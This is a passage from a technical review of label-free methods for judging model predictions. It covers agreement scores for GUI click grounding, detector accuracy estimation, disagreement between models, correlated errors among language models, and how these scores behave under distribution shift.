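The edge problem is probably common. With a ratio of 0.5, the crop crosses an edge whenever the first click is within 250 units of one, which covers three quarters of the screen, including where menus and toolbars usually are. Suppose the first click is exactly right on an icon at (50, 50). The crop covers only 0 to 300 in each direction, so after enlargement the icon is at (167, 167). A second click exactly on the icon is then 471 units from the center of the enlarged image, even though both clicks are correct. Measuring the distance between the two clicks on the original screenshot would avoid this.

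More fundamentally, *c* measures the error of the first click, but the system acts on the second. If the second click always hit the target, as the derivation assumes, there would be no errors for *c* to predict. The score can work only to the extent that a bad first click makes the second more likely to miss.

For KV-Ground-8B, a model specialised in clicking, zoom distance only weakly separated right from wrong final clicks on ScreenSpot-Pro, with an AUROC of 0.60.

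| Zoom distance | Right final clicks | Wrong final clicks | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 404 | 60 | 87.1% |
| 30–80 | 86 | 15 | 85.1% |
| 80–150 | 81 | 25 | 76.4% |
| 150–250 | 138 | 35 | 79.8% |
| 250 or more | 557 | 180 | 75.6% |

Rejecting every click in the bottom row would block about three correct clicks for each wrong one. It would not stop the 60 wrong clicks in the top row, where the two clicks agree most closely.

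The AUROC for a general model, Qwen3.5-27B, was 0.59. Kim and Chelikavada could measure it on only 1,097 of the 1,581 screenshots because the model's coordinates were unreadable on the rest, which were mostly harder.

Comparing the two models suggests that zoom distance mainly identifies easy screenshots. KV-Ground's average distance was 197 where both models were right, 292 where only KV-Ground was right, and 290 where both were wrong. Outside the easy screenshots, distance hardly separates KV-Ground's correct clicks from its errors.

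### Agreement compared with other scores

The broadest comparison is ARGUS, a benchmark by Kumar and colleagues that covers 27 scores, four open models and four datasets. For every screenshot, they collected one ordinary click, five random samples, three clicks with the instruction reworded and three with the image altered. The image alterations were stronger colours, random noise and heavier JPEG compression, none of which moves the target.

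They treated clicks within 50 pixels of each other as the same place and calculated the entropy of the resulting groups. Entropy is zero if all the clicks fall in one group and highest if each click has its own group. The table gives the AUROC of this measure for samples, reworded instructions and altered images. "Output probability" is the probability the model gave the coordinates it wrote in a single run. The last column is SAPLMA, a small network trained on labelled clicks to predict errors from the model's hidden states, which are the numbers the model computes internally before it answers.

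| Dataset and model | Accuracy | Samples | Reworded instructions | Altered images | Output probability | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ScreenSpot-v2** | | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88.3% | 0.691 | 0.692 | 0.641 | 0.724 | 0.817 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 92.7% | 0.733 | 0.674 | 0.637 | 0.664 | 0.764 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 87.8% | 0.808 | 0.725 | 0.698 | 0.714 | 0.762 |
| POINTS-GUI-G-8B | 95.5% | 0.676 | 0.569 | 0.598 | 0.693 | 0.843 |
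| **ScreenSpot-Pro** | | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 27.4% | 0.799 | 0.723 | 0.734 | 0.873 | 0.883 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 44.7% | 0.505 | 0.711 | 0.735 | 0.804 | 0.889 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 40.7% | 0.814 | 0.759 | 0.767 | 0.780 | 0.877 |
| POINTS-GUI-G-8B | 58.3% | 0.620 | 0.602 | 0.614 | 0.766 | 0.881 |

Agreement across views identifies correct clicks better than chance, but only moderately well. For all four models, it ranked clicks slightly better on the hard dataset than on the easy one, whether the views came from reworded instructions or altered images. However, clicks that agree will still be wrong more often on a dataset where most clicks are wrong.

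Output probability did better than agreement across altered images in all eight rows and better than agreement across reworded instructions in six, even though the probabilities of a coordinate's digits can misrepresent how unsure a model is about a place.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to agreement. Three clicks can form one, two or three groups, so a score based on them has only three possible values and can't rank finely. Kumar and colleagues also chose the three image alterations in a trial with only 20 screenshots. The chosen alterations had AUROCs from 0.690 to 0.725, but each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.12, so other alterations might have worked better.

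Resampling gave the least predictable results. It had the highest AUROC of any column for UI-TARS on ScreenSpot-v2 but was no better than chance for Qwen2.5-VL-72B on ScreenSpot-Pro. Rewording the instructions and altering the images both gave AUROCs above 0.7 for that model on the same screenshots. Resampling reached 0.774 for the 72B model on OSWorld-G, another set of desktop screenshots, so the failure may be specific to ScreenSpot-Pro or to that batch of samples.

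Scores computed from hidden states were the best in 13 of the 16 pairs of model and dataset. They require labelled clicks and access to the model's internals, so users of closed systems can't use them. In two of the other three pairs, both with UI-TARS, the best score combined output probability with agreement among samples. On ScreenSpot-v2, this combined score reached 0.842, compared with 0.808 for agreement alone and 0.714 for output probability alone.

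### Near misses and distant ones

Agreement is more useful for estimating how badly a click missed. This matters because a click just outside a button may do nothing, while one on an unrelated control may start an unwanted action. Kumar and colleagues tested how well each score ranked the incorrect clicks by their distance from the target, relative to the target's size. In 11 of the 16 combinations, the best score was based wholly or partly on agreement, usually among samples. The same score was best at both ranking misses and separating correct clicks from incorrect ones in only two combinations.

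This is plausible because agreement between clicks is measured by their distance on the screen. If a model's clicks land at opposite ends of a toolbar, its error is likely to be large. Hidden states can indicate that something is wrong without showing how far the click is from the correct location.

### Commercial models

Outsiders can't see the hidden states of commercial models, and none of the three systems in ARGUS returned output probabilities. That left eight scores that use neither. The table shows four of them, including the confidence that a model states when asked.

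| Dataset and model | Accuracy | Samples | Reworded instructions | Altered images | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ScreenSpot-v2** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.0% | 0.680 | 0.592 | 0.685 | 0.556 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.2% | 0.507 | 0.479 | 0.483 | 0.524 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.7% | 0.557 | 0.516 | 0.875 | 0.966 |
| **ScreenSpot-Pro** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.7% | 0.704 | 0.649 | 0.709 | 0.711 |
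| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.1% | 0.690 | 0.666 | 0.669 | 0.695 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.3% | 0.729 | 0.657 | 0.775 | 0.817 |

Every form of agreement was close to chance at identifying Claude's correct clicks in ScreenSpot-v2. Claude's accuracy was also strangely low for such easy screens, at 45.2%, while much smaller open models score about 90%. The way Claude reported coordinates may explain both results. Kumar and colleagues had to shrink large screenshots before sending them to Claude and then convert its answers back, and Claude sometimes gave pixel positions when it was asked for fractions of the screen. A scaling error would put every click on a screenshot in the same wrong place, so agreement couldn't detect it.

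Gemini's stated confidence on ScreenSpot-v2 was almost always near zero or near one. It clicked correctly in 95.2% of the 125 cases with high stated confidence and 2.0% of the 148 cases with low stated confidence.

These accuracies also come from single clicks without tools. GPT-5.4 reached 85.4% on ScreenSpot-Pro when it could use software to crop and enlarge the screenshot repeatedly. ARGUS does not show whether the scores would work as well on the errors that remain with such tools.

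In six of the 12 combinations of vendor and dataset, the best score was the share of random samples that landed within 50 pixels of the ordinary click. In the other six, it was one of two versions of stated confidence. Reworded instructions and altered images did not give the best score in any combination.

The best score on an open model may not be the best on a commercial one. Kumar and colleagues ranked the scores by AUROC for each combination of model and dataset, then calculated the rank correlations between combinations. The correlation averaged 0.79 for the same open model on two different datasets, 0.69 for two open models on the same dataset, and only 0.08 between Qwen2.5-VL-72B and the commercial models.

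The shorter list of scores doesn't explain the drop, because the average correlation between open models was still 0.62 with the same eight scores. But a ranking of eight items is noisy, and the individual correlations with commercial models ran from −0.76 to 0.88. All of those correlations involve one open model, whose resampling scores failed on ScreenSpot-Pro, so another open model might have matched the commercial models better. The average correlation between commercial systems was also only 0.13. Anyone who wants to score a closed model's clicks therefore has to compare the candidate scores on labelled clicks from that model.

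### Changing the page or the instruction

In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) edited the code of saved web pages and rendered them again, rather than altering the pixels of screenshots, so they could record exactly where each target had moved. They changed the style and order of the page's elements, reduced the page to 70% zoom, or shrank the text. They tested three related seven-billion-parameter models on 390 targets, each with two kinds of instruction and with written reasoning on or off, for 4,680 comparisons per change.

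Before any change, the models were right in about 69% of cases. Combining this figure with the counts of changed outcomes gives the following rates:

| Change to the page | Right clicks that became wrong | Wrong clicks that became right |
|---|---|---|
| New style | 12% | 22% |
| Smaller text | 8% | 16% |
| 70% zoom | 15% | 17% |

After a change of style or text size, wrong clicks changed outcome about twice as often as correct ones. An agreement score depends on this kind of difference, and the table understates it because a click that moves from one wrong place to another doesn't count as a change. After zooming out, correct clicks changed outcome almost as often as wrong ones, because smaller targets are harder to hit. This perturbation therefore makes trustworthy predictions look unreliable too.

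The style change barely affected overall accuracy, although it altered the outcome in 14.9% of comparisons. Zooming out altered the outcome in a similar share, 15.5%, but lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 points, depending on the model and the type of instruction.

Wang and colleagues also saw models click where the target had been before the zoom. Such a click seems perfectly stable unless the user converts the clicks from before and after the zoom to the same coordinate system.

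The type of instruction affected accuracy much more than page design did. Wang and colleagues compared direct instructions (click "Submit") with relational ones (click the button above "Email"). With relational instructions, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 65.8% for GTA1-7B, from 86.9% to 45.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 91.0% to 35.0% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B.

Jandial, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Grounders Truly Understand UI Elements?*, wrote roughly 17 valid descriptions for each of 100 targets on Windows screens, some based on appearance and others on position. The share of clicks that missed the target ranged from 13.5% to 77.4% across 12 models. In a separate test that varied only the language of the instructions, the range was 1.3% to 14.0%.

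This may explain why reworded instructions were a weak basis for agreement in ARGUS. Light paraphrasing hardly affects a model's clicks, so many wrong ones will stay the same. Describing the target by its neighbours affects them far more, but the writer must know which element is the target. Such descriptions are therefore useful for testing a model in advance but rarely available when it is in use.

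Jandial and colleagues also measured the spread of clicks for each target relative to the target's size. Cropping the screenshot around the target brought the clicks closer together for all 12 models, but increased the share that missed for eight of them. For UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the average distance from the clicks' common centre fell from 0.30 to 0.24 of the target's diagonal, while misses rose from 20.6% to 33.2%. A crop leaves less room for clicks to spread out, so they can move closer together even if the model understands the target no better. Distance-based scores are therefore comparable only between images that leave clicks similar room to spread.

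### Look-alikes and second models

Many controls on a screen look almost the same. Wang and colleagues describe models that mistake a spreadsheet's formula bar for the browser's search bar, because both are white rectangles near the top. A small change to the image leaves both rectangles in place, so a model that chose the wrong one may well choose it again.

Sato, Sanda and colleagues (2026), in *FORUM*, studied the same kind of error in photographs. In each of their 1,142 test cases, the model must find one object among several of the same type, such as the car that isn't silver. They argue that resampling one model tends to repeat such a mistake, but that a model with a different design and different training data is less likely to make it.

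The method takes one box from each of three models, finds the region that the most models support, and returns the box there that overlaps best with the others. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, it was right in 69.8% of cases, compared with 65.1% for the best single model and 70.2% for averaging the boxes. At a threshold of 0.9, averaging fell to 16.7%, while returning one of the original boxes gave 37.2%. Agreement between models thus helped mainly to find the right object, and returning an original box instead of an average made the box more accurate.

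Sato and colleagues also found that predictions were right more often when more of the models agreed. They found that errors had a correlation of 0.47 between models from different families and 0.63 between models from the same family. Errors are presumably even more correlated between samples from a single model.

Using a model from a different family helps, but less than it may sound. Suppose two models are each wrong on 35% of photographs. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 12%. With a correlation of 0.63, both are wrong on 27%, and with 0.47, on 23%. Some of these shared failures will still show up as disagreement, because the two models can pick different wrong objects, but when both pick the same look-alike, their agreement makes the wrong answer seem more reliable.

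## Can agreement measure a whole model's accuracy without labels?

A company that moves a vehicle detector from one city to another may only want to know whether it still works about as well as before, or whether a newer version would do better. Both questions are about average performance, not which predicted boxes are wrong, so an agreement score can sometimes answer them even if it is poor at judging single boxes.

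Agreement can measure a whole model's accuracy without labels because errors on individual images partly cancel out when the scores are averaged. Suppose a score misjudges the accuracy on each image by about 0.30, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, with errors that are independent between images. The average over 400 images will be off by only about 0.015, which is 0.30 divided by the square root of 400. But if every score is also shifted up by 0.20, the average will be 0.20 too high however many images there are.

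A constant overestimate doesn't affect comparisons. If a detector's scores are 0.20 too high in both cities, the difference between the cities is still correct. If two detectors' scores are both 0.20 too high, the better detector still scores higher. Comparing datasets therefore requires the overestimate to be the same across datasets, while comparing models requires it to be the same across models, and a score can meet one requirement without meeting the other.

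A model's average confidence can also be used to estimate its accuracy without labels. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) found that average confidence overstates accuracy on new data, but that its change from familiar to new data helps estimate accuracy. Suppose a classifier has an accuracy of 76% and an average confidence of 82% on labelled images, and its average confidence falls to 70% on new ones. Subtracting the 12-point drop from the known accuracy gives an estimate of 64%. This method takes little computation, so it is a natural baseline for any agreement score for whole datasets.

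### Box stability and the accuracy of a detector

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization across Environments*, proposed the box stability score to estimate a detector's mean average precision on unlabelled images. They run the detector once normally and once with dropout applied to its internal features. They then pair the boxes from the two runs with the Hungarian algorithm and average the overlap of the pairs over the dataset. This method perturbs the model rather than the image, so it requires access to the model's internals.

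The researchers estimated accuracy from stability by fitting a straight line relating the two on labelled data. For vehicle detection, they used ten image collections, including street scenes from KITTI and Cityscapes. They drew 250 images from each collection and applied three random changes, such as sharpening or rotation, repeating this to make 50 altered sets per collection. They then fitted the line on the 450 sets from nine collections and used it to estimate the detector's precision on the tenth.

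Across the altered sets, stability accounted for more than 94% of the variance in precision. On the ten held-out collections, where true precision ranged from 25.2% to 41.2%, the estimates were off by 2.25 percentage points on average. The best of five baselines, average thresholded confidence, was off by 4.46 points. It estimates accuracy as the share of predictions above a confidence level chosen on labelled data.

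Using the detector's average precision on the other nine collections as a guess would give an error of 5.0 points. Box stability more than halves this error, but four of the five baselines do worse than the guess. On nine pedestrian collections, the guess would be off by 5.8 points and box stability by 3.29. The best baseline is only slightly worse than box stability, at 3.42.

Yang and colleagues expect the method to work only when precision is above about 15%, because a detector that misses most objects leaves few boxes to compare. True precision was below that level on two of the pedestrian collections, at 13.3% and 11.8%, and the estimates were off by 5.2 and 6.3 points.

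The same score correlated only weakly with accuracy on single images and boxes. About 50 images were enough for a useful estimate, with an error of roughly 2.5 points.

### Candidate boxes from a single run

Yoo, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability*, avoid running the detector a second time. Many detectors first propose many overlapping boxes, then use a step called non-maximum suppression to keep the most confident box in each cluster and delete the others. Prediction Consistency and Reliability (PCR) uses the deleted boxes as evidence of the detector's accuracy.

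Its consistency score compares each surviving box with the smallest box that encloses all the candidates overlapping it. The score averages the two boxes' IoU with a measure of how close their centres are, and gives nearly all the weight to surviving boxes with a confidence below 0.5. Consistency had a correlation of −0.84 with precision, so more agreement here is a sign of lower precision. When candidates with even lower confidence cluster around a low-confidence box, the detector is probably making repeated detections where there is no real object.

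The reliability score is roughly the share of candidate boxes that have high confidence and surround a high-confidence surviving box. The score rose with precision (correlation 0.86). How to interpret agreement between boxes therefore depends on how confident the detector is in them.

Yoo and colleagues fitted a line on both scores and tested it on the same ten vehicle and nine pedestrian collections. They used four detectors and two kinds of labelled data for the fit. One kind followed Yang and colleagues' alterations, and the other added noise, blur, fog and similar corruptions at five strengths. The held-out collection was unaltered in both cases. The table gives the error in percentage points, averaged over the four detectors.

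| Method | Vehicles, altered sets | Vehicles, corrupted sets | Pedestrians, altered sets | Pedestrians, corrupted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCR | 4.4 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| Box stability | 4.9 | 9.0 | 4.1 | 8.3 |
| Share of boxes with high confidence | 5.9 | 9.6 | 6.4 | 8.5 |
| Share of boxes with low entropy | 6.1 | 11.2 | 5.9 | 9.1 |
| Average confidence | 7.6 | 11.0 | 5.1 | 7.0 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 7.1 | 11.2 | 6.1 | 7.1 |

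PCR had the lowest error in every column, though box stability beat it for one of the detectors on vehicles. The difference between columns matters more to a user, because fitting the line on corrupted sets roughly doubled the error of box stability even though the images being judged were the same. So the labelled data used for the fit affected the estimate about as much as the choice of score did.

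In another test that supports this, Yoo and colleagues fitted the line on one strength of corruption at a time. PCR's error rose from 3.6 points at the mildest strength to 12.3 at the strongest, and box stability's error rose from 4.8 to 23.3. The growing mismatch between the corrupted sets and the unaltered test images probably explains much of both increases.

PCR's consistency score and box stability barely correlate (0.05), so they seem to measure different things. Combining the two methods lowered the vehicle error on corrupted sets from 5.7 to 5.0 points.

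### The Cumulative Consensus Score

In *Cumulative Consensus Score*, Manoharan, Yin and colleagues (2025) compare two object detectors on the same unlabelled images, for example to decide whether a new version should replace an old one. They run each detector on nine views of an image, made by changing its brightness, contrast, sharpness or colour, or by adding slight blur or noise. These changes don't move the objects, so the boxes from different views can be compared directly.

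For every ordered pair of views, the calculation has four steps:

1. Fill a matrix with the IoU of each box in one view (the rows) and each box in the other (the columns).
2. Replace every value below 0.5 with zero.
3. Take the largest value in each row, which is the best match for that box.
4. Add these values and divide by the number of boxes in the row view.

The Cumulative Consensus Score is the average over all ordered pairs. Manoharan and colleagues give an example with three views, in which the detector draws two boxes on views 1 and 2 but only one on view 3:

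| Row view and column view | Overlaps of the matching boxes | Pair score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.5625 and 0.5 | 0.531 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.5625 and 0.5 | 0.531 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.473, replaced with zero | 0 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.473, replaced with zero | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.588, with no match for the other box | 0.294 |
| 3 and 2 | 0.588 | 0.588 |

The average is 0.324. Without the threshold it would be 0.442, so one overlap just below 0.5 lowers the score by more than a quarter. Several boxes can also share the same best match, so duplicate boxes around one car don't lower the score. The Hungarian algorithm doesn't allow shared matches.

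In their main test, Manoharan and colleagues trained two detectors, a Faster R-CNN and a RetinaNet, on 2,000 cars and 2,000 trucks from the Open Images collection. They ran both on 1,000 KITTI images and asked whether the detector with the higher consensus score also did better against the true boxes. They used three measures of accuracy:

- F1 combines the share of predicted boxes that are correct with the share of true objects found.
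- Probabilistic detection quality combines the placement of a box with the probability given to the right class.
- Optimal correction cost measures how much work it would take to turn the predictions into the true boxes.

They excluded near-ties, which were images where the two detectors differed by 0.15 or less on either the consensus score or the accuracy measure.

| Accuracy measure | Near-ties left out | Images considered | Same detector better | Different detector better | Agreement |
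|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 822 | 178 | 166 | 12 | 93.26% |
| Probabilistic detection quality | 929 | 71 | 67 | 4 | 94.37% |
| Optimal correction cost | 851 | 149 | 136 | 13 | 91.28% |

The consensus score therefore identified the detector with the clearly better F1 on 166 of 1,000 images. Leaving out near-ties is reasonable, since small differences mean little, but a user without labels can't do the same, because they can see when two consensus scores are close but not when two F1 scores are. The consensus scores may differ widely on some images where the detectors are equally accurate, and these images count as near-ties in the table. So the chance that a large gap in consensus scores reflects a real gap in accuracy could be well below 93%.

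Manoharan and colleagues also used their results to choose the margin of 0.15. Following a rule they had set in advance, they inspected the disagreements and chose the smallest margin between 0.10 and 0.20 at which most of the remaining ones had an understandable cause, such as missing labels.

They also report a rank correlation of 0.85 between the differences in consensus score and in F1. However, they say they first removed the near-ties and the images where the two measures disagreed. If each detector does better on about half of the remaining images, matching signs alone produce a correlation of about 0.75, even if the sizes of the differences are unrelated. The correlation for F1 is somewhat higher than that, but the one for probabilistic detection quality, 0.75, is not.

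Two other pairs of detectors gave similar agreement rates, from 87.7% to 98.0%, so the result doesn't depend on one pair. But all three pairs were ordinary detectors trained on the same collection, so they probably have similar faults.

### A detector that always returns the same box

A program that draws one box in the middle of every picture, whatever the picture shows, gets a Cumulative Consensus Score of 1. Its boxes are identical on all nine views, so every overlap and every pair score is 1. A working detector can at best match that score, and it scores lower if its boxes move by a pixel between views.

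Real detectors can have milder versions of this fault. One trained on dashboard footage might learn to draw a box around the bonnet of the car carrying the camera in every frame. Another might find only one large car out of ten on a street, in every view. If its single box never moves, it scores 1, although its F1 is 0.18. A detector that finds all ten cars, with an average overlap of 0.9 between views, scores lower, at 0.9.

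In their experiments, Manoharan and colleagues divided by the number of objects detected in the original image at a lower confidence threshold, instead of the number of boxes in each view. This lowers the score of a detector that has weak evidence for the nine missing cars, but not the score of the program with one fixed box. The rule for empty views creates the opposite problem, because a detector that correctly draws nothing on an empty road gets a score of 0, the lowest possible value.

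Yang and colleagues fit a line relating stability to accuracy on labelled datasets. This method would reveal the problem with a detector that always predicts the same box, because its stability would be perfect on every dataset while its accuracy varied, making the line useless for predicting accuracy. Comparing two detectors' raw scores provides no such check. For example, Li and colleagues' smallest brain-scan model had the highest average agreement but was not the most accurate.

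### Disagreement between separately trained models

In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) compared models instead of views. They trained pairs of networks on the same images, with different random starting points or a different order of the images. The two networks in a pair disagreed on about as many new images as each got wrong. With 10,000 training images from CIFAR-10, networks with different starting points disagreed on 30.7% of test images and had an error rate of 33.7%.

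They proved that the two shares are equal on average if the group of networks is calibrated. To see why, suppose there are two classes, and 80% of the networks label each photograph in a set "cat" while 20% label it "dog". Two randomly chosen networks disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.32. Calibration means that 80% of these photographs show cats. A random network is wrong on a cat 20% of the time and on a dog 80%, so its error rate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 0.32. The two rates are also equal for any other split of the votes, and therefore for the whole dataset.

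Disagreement equals the error rate over the whole set, but not on any single photograph. Disagreement is 0.32 on every photograph, while the error rate is 0.20 on each cat and 0.80 on each dog. The differences cancel when averaged over the set, but you can't tell from the votes which photographs are of dogs.

The proof doesn't depend on where the variation comes from, so it also applies to views. If the share of views assigned each label were calibrated, the disagreement rate between two random views would equal the average error. Calibration is a demanding condition for views from a single network to meet.

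If calibration fails, the equality fails too. Suppose the votes stay the same on new data but only half of the photographs show cats. The error rate rises to 0.50, while disagreement stays at 0.32. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular because checking calibration on new data requires labels, and someone with labels could measure the error directly. In their experiments with 25 networks, calibration got worse as disagreement rose, and worse still on images from a different source. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge in their own paper that checking calibration requires labels.

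In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found a relation that doesn't require calibration. They measured how often each pair of networks in large collections agreed on familiar images and on new ones. They then converted these shares with Φ⁻¹, as Pitas and Arbel do, and plotted one against the other. On many datasets the points fell on a straight line, and the networks' accuracies fell on almost the same line.

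Agreement requires no labels, so a user can fit the line to agreement and predict accuracy from it. For CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial fog, the agreement line had a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. If a network has 95% accuracy on clear pictures, Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645, and the line gives 0.870 × 1.645 − 0.239, or 1.192. Applying Φ converts this to an estimated accuracy of 88.3% in fog. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.4%.

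A user can also see without labels whether the agreement points form a line, and if they don't, the method's estimates may be unreliable. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides from several hospitals, the line accounted for only 23% of the variance in agreement, and the best version of the method was off by 5.5 points, compared with 1 to 4 points on most of the other datasets.

### When models share their mistakes

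*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test that shows how often such relations fail. It applied ten label-free methods to 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets with some form of distribution shift. For each dataset, it measured the rank correlation between a method's scores and the models' true accuracies. The table gives results for agreement between models, based on Baek and colleagues' method, the stability of one model's labels across perturbed copies, and average thresholded confidence.

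| Dataset | Agreement between models | Label stability across copies | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with corruptions | 0.991 | 0.818 | 0.951 |
| ObjectNet (objects from unusual angles) | 0.973 | 0.875 | 0.794 |
| ImageNet-A (pictures chosen to fool classifiers) | 0.197 | 0.818 | 0.503 |
| RxRx1 (cell images from new batches) | 0.979 | −0.538 | 0.983 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides) | −0.637 | −0.513 | 0.296 |
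| CelebA (faces) | 0.162 | 0.027 | 0.392 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | −0.530 | −0.786 | 0.052 |

Agreement between models had a correlation with accuracy above 0.7 on 20 of the 29 datasets, and thresholded confidence did on 19. Label stability did on 15 of the 27 datasets for which Yu and colleagues report it. Earlier studies had relied heavily on artificial corruptions, which were among the easiest cases. The correlations were negative on the tissue slides and chest X-rays, so choosing the model with the most stable labels there would tend to give one of the less accurate models.

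The failure may come from misleading associations in the training data. Most blond people in CelebA's training photographs of faces are women, and the test uses blond men. Models learn to associate blond hair with women and confidently label the men as not blond. A model that relies more on this shortcut may be both more consistent and less accurate. When Yu and colleagues tested on seven groups without such a misleading association, the failure disappeared, and label stability had correlations between 0.76 and 0.85 in every group.

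The networks in the *Exactness at Inference* (2026) ensemble shared a mistake, as did the ensemble from Jiménez and colleagues, but here the networks' design caused it. Beyond the range of the training data, their predictions all continued in a straight line in the same direction, and their disagreement was only 9% of their error.

Language models from different companies share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

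This matters when a developer uses one model's answers in place of labels to grade another. Suppose the grading model is right on 90% of questions, and the other is right on 70% and fails every question that the grader fails. If they choose the same wrong option on 60% of the questions they both fail, they agree on 76% of all questions, so agreement overstates the second model's accuracy by 6 points. Kim and colleagues found this kind of inflation for models less accurate than the grader, especially those from the grader's company. For models more accurate than the grader, this method understated accuracy.

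Two studies from 2026 found even closer agreement on errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* found that models which failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model at 90.5%.

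A more cautious approach uses disagreement to calculate a lower limit on accuracy instead of an estimate. *ODD* (2025) trains a second model, called a critic, to agree with the first on familiar data but disagree as much as possible on new data. The more the two disagree on the new data, the lower the limit. The limit can be too low, so the method restrains the critic where new and familiar data overlap. In tests on artificial data, the limit moved closer to the true accuracy as the overlap increased. The limit is therefore least informative when the new data differ most from the familiar data, which is also when users have the least other evidence to rely on.

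## What happens to agreement scores when the data change?

Researchers can control distribution shift most easily in image classification, where they can add a known amount of noise to a photograph, or change how often each class appears, and keep everything else the same. On clean photographs, agreement ranked predictions slightly worse than maximum softmax probability, which needs no extra runs. Agreement could still be worth the extra runs under shift, when a classifier's confidence becomes less trustworthy.

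### Noise, blur and weather

Kalita and Singh tested this on CIFAR-10-C, a public set of CIFAR-10 pictures damaged in 19 ways, including noise, blur, fog and compression, at five strengths. They used the 14 networks that other developers had trained on CIFAR-10, and created each view by further altering an already damaged picture. Across all the corruptions combined, the consistency score had an AUROC of 0.828, against 0.835 for maximum softmax probability. The consistency score trailed by more (0.737 against 0.815) in a separate test with six corruptions they created themselves and four networks with frozen main layers.

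The pooled figure combines results that differ widely by type of damage. The consistency score beat the logit margin by 0.05 to 0.11 under four kinds of noise. It trailed the margin by about 0.04 under blur, and was about level or worse under weather effects and digital faults.

Blurring was the most useful of the six perturbations on noisy pictures. A score based on the blurred view alone reached 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin, because blurring partly removes the noise. The blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its eight neighbours, which preserves large shapes but partly cancels random noise that differs from pixel to pixel. At the strength that Kalita and Singh used, it removes about 36% of the noise if each pixel's noise is independent. A classifier that recognised a ship from its hull will probably still label the blurred picture a ship, while one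 that mistook the speckle for a frog's skin may change its label.

When pictures are noisy, agreement can add information that the logits don't contain. Two noisy pictures can have the same logits even though one prediction depends on the object and the other on the noise, and blurring changes the second prediction more. Agreement doesn't help in this way when a picture is already blurred, because blurring it again removes more of the object and none of the other five perturbations restores the lost detail.

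Kalita and Singh also fitted a statistical model that combined ordinary confidence scores with the consistency measures, to see how much the consistency measures added. The gain grew with overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.88 across the 19 corruptions. Under noise, overconfidence averaged 0.38. A classifier that is right half the time with an average confidence of 88% would have the same overconfidence. When wrong predictions have probabilities as high as correct ones, a single run can't separate them, so agreement adds more. But measuring overconfidence requires labels, so a user can't tell from unlabelled pictures how large the gain will be.

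### Using the gain on new kinds of damage

The gain under noise was 0.13 when Kalita and Singh fitted the combined model on labelled pictures with the same corruption. Few deployed systems have such pictures, so they repeated the test with other data for the fit:

| Pictures used to fit the combined model | Pictures used to test it | Change in AUROC from adding consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Same type of noise | Noise | +0.13 |
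| All other corruptions, including other types of noise | Noise | +0.067 |
| Clean pictures | Noise | +0.009 |
| Other families of corruption, with no noise | Noise | +0.002 |
| Other families of corruption, with no blur | Blur | −0.046 |
| Other families of corruption, with no digital faults | Digital faults | −0.012 |

The combined model learns how much weight to give each score. On clean pictures the margin is nearly sufficient, so a model fitted to them gives consistency little weight, and it uses the same weights on noisy pictures. On blurred pictures, using weights learned from other corruptions produced a worse ranking than leaving consistency out.

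Kalita and Singh conclude that consistency helps only under a shift that someone has already observed and labelled. But in their results, the plain consistency score, which has no weights fitted to any corruption, beat the margin on noisy pictures. A user who knows that a camera produces noisy pictures could therefore switch to this score without labelling any of them. The user would still need to know the type of damage, because the same switch would make the ranking worse on blurred pictures.

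Results for labels may not hold for bounding boxes. Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg (2024), in *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability*, trained networks to predict a label and a box for single objects cut from traffic scenes. Heavy rain harmed the labels more than the boxes, and heavy fog did the reverse. They estimated uncertainty with dropout, which worked best in the layers that extract visual features when it rained and in the last layers when it was foggy.

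### Noticing a shift and estimating its cost

The consistency score also gave poor estimates of overall accuracy on the corrupted pictures. Kalita and Singh estimated accuracy with average thresholded confidence, the share of predictions that score above a set level. The estimates were off by an average of 4.9 percentage points when the score was maximum softmax probability, but by 12.4 points when it was consistency. That was worse than using average confidence, which was off by 9.1 points.

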